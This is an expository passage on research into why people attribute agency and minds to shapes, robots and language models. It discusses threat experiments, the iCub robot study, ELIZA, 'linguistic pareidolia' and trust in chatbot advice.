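David Maij and colleagues (2019) ran six experiments to test whether threat makes people see agents or intentions that aren't there. They tried to make people feel threatened with frightening pictures, horror music or virtual reality, then gave them tasks such as detecting a human figure among moving dots or judging whether moving shapes were acting intentionally. People who had been through the threatening experience didn't make more of these mistakes.

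This counts against the idea that fear makes the detector more sensitive, which is how people often explain mistaking a coat on a door for a burglar. It doesn't rule out a detector that is equally sensitive all the time. The participants also knew they were safe in a laboratory, and someone alone in a forest at night might respond differently.

In *Chasing the supernatural*, participants moved a disc around a screen while one of many identical discs chased it, and they could escape only by working out which one. Their performance was related to whether they reported sensing gods or other spiritual beings, which fits the idea that both are related to perceiving agency. But one disc really was programmed to chase them, so the task measured how well people found a real chaser, not how often they imagined one.

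Seeing agency might also be useful for reasons unrelated to danger. In the darts experiment, predicting each dart's turns from its previous movements would have meant keeping track of a lot. Expecting the dart to keep facing the disc would have been far simpler. Nguyen and van Buren (2025), in *Good intentions*, make this point about darts and report that people prefer to watch shapes that look goal-directed. People may enjoy finding a description that saves them work.

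Even if Barrett is right that people can't choose whether they sense an agent, this doesn't explain why some still believe in it after a second look. Freire and colleagues describe Pascal Boyer's view that humanlike gods and spirits are easy to remember and pass on, which would help belief in them spread to people who have never sensed one themselves.

### Choosing an explanation for a robot

Serena Marchesi and colleagues (2019) showed people short series of photographs of iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, in everyday situations. For each series, participants moved a slider between a mental and a mechanical explanation of what the robot did. In one, iCub is playing cards and leans towards its opponent. The mental explanation was that it was trying to cheat by looking at the other player's cards, and the mechanical one was that it had lost its balance for a moment. On a scale from 0 (completely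 mechanical) to 100 (completely mental), the average answer was about 41.

People leaned slightly towards mechanical explanations, even for a robot with a face and in scenes that suggested a story. Their answers varied a lot between scenes and between people. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people can't help explaining a robot's behaviour by its beliefs and goals. But participants had time to think and could see both explanations, whereas Heider and Simmel's students had to come up with their own, so a participant could get the impression that iCub is peeking at the cards and still put the slider near 0.

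Culture seems to affect these considered judgements. Freire and colleagues describe work in which Spatola and others asked people how plausible they found different interpretations of scenes with robots. East Asian participants who believed more strongly that objects can have spirits were more willing to attribute thought to robots, but not emotion. Among Western participants, the same belief was linked to attributing emotion but not thought. A reflex that worked the same way in everyone wouldn't produce this difference by itself, although both groups might still have started from the same impression.

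### Knowing that it is a program

Everyone who watched Heider and Simmel's film knew they were looking at shapes, but this knowledge made no obvious difference to the stories they told. People may find it even harder to treat conversation as the output of a mechanism. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's own statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was a program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

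Freire and colleagues think that knowing you are talking to a computer may likewise not be enough to stop you responding to a language model as if it had a mind. They call this "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Fluent, responsive language gives people the impression that someone is behind it, whether or not there is good evidence for that. The analogy is helpful because people who see a face in a cloud rarely believe the cloud has one. It is limited, though, because we can easily check that a cloud has no face, while experts disagree about which mental states, if any, a language model has.

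In a 2025 experiment, Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming asked 410 people which mental states a language model could have. The participants then answered a series of questions and could revise their answers after seeing the model's advice. People who thought the model was more intelligent were more likely to take its advice. Those who credited it with more feelings and experiences were, if anything, less likely to. This makes sense if people decide how far to rely on a chatbot by how capable they think it is, since having feelings wouldn't make it better at answering questions.

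The experiment measured what people believed after thinking about it, so it cannot show whether they also had an impression of a mind they could not get rid of.

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have argued that ELIZA quickly stops seeming like a real speaker in conversation, whereas a language model doesn't. Freire and colleagues reply that language models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that if they do stay consistent, this may only strengthen the illusion. Cappelen and Dever may still be right about how the two programs seem to users. One possible reason is that someone who learns ELIZA's rules can often use them to guess its next reply, whereas knowing that a language model was trained to predict text doesn't tell them what it will say about their holiday plans. To predict that, they have to ask what a helpful and well-informed assistant would say, which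 means going back to the intentional stance.
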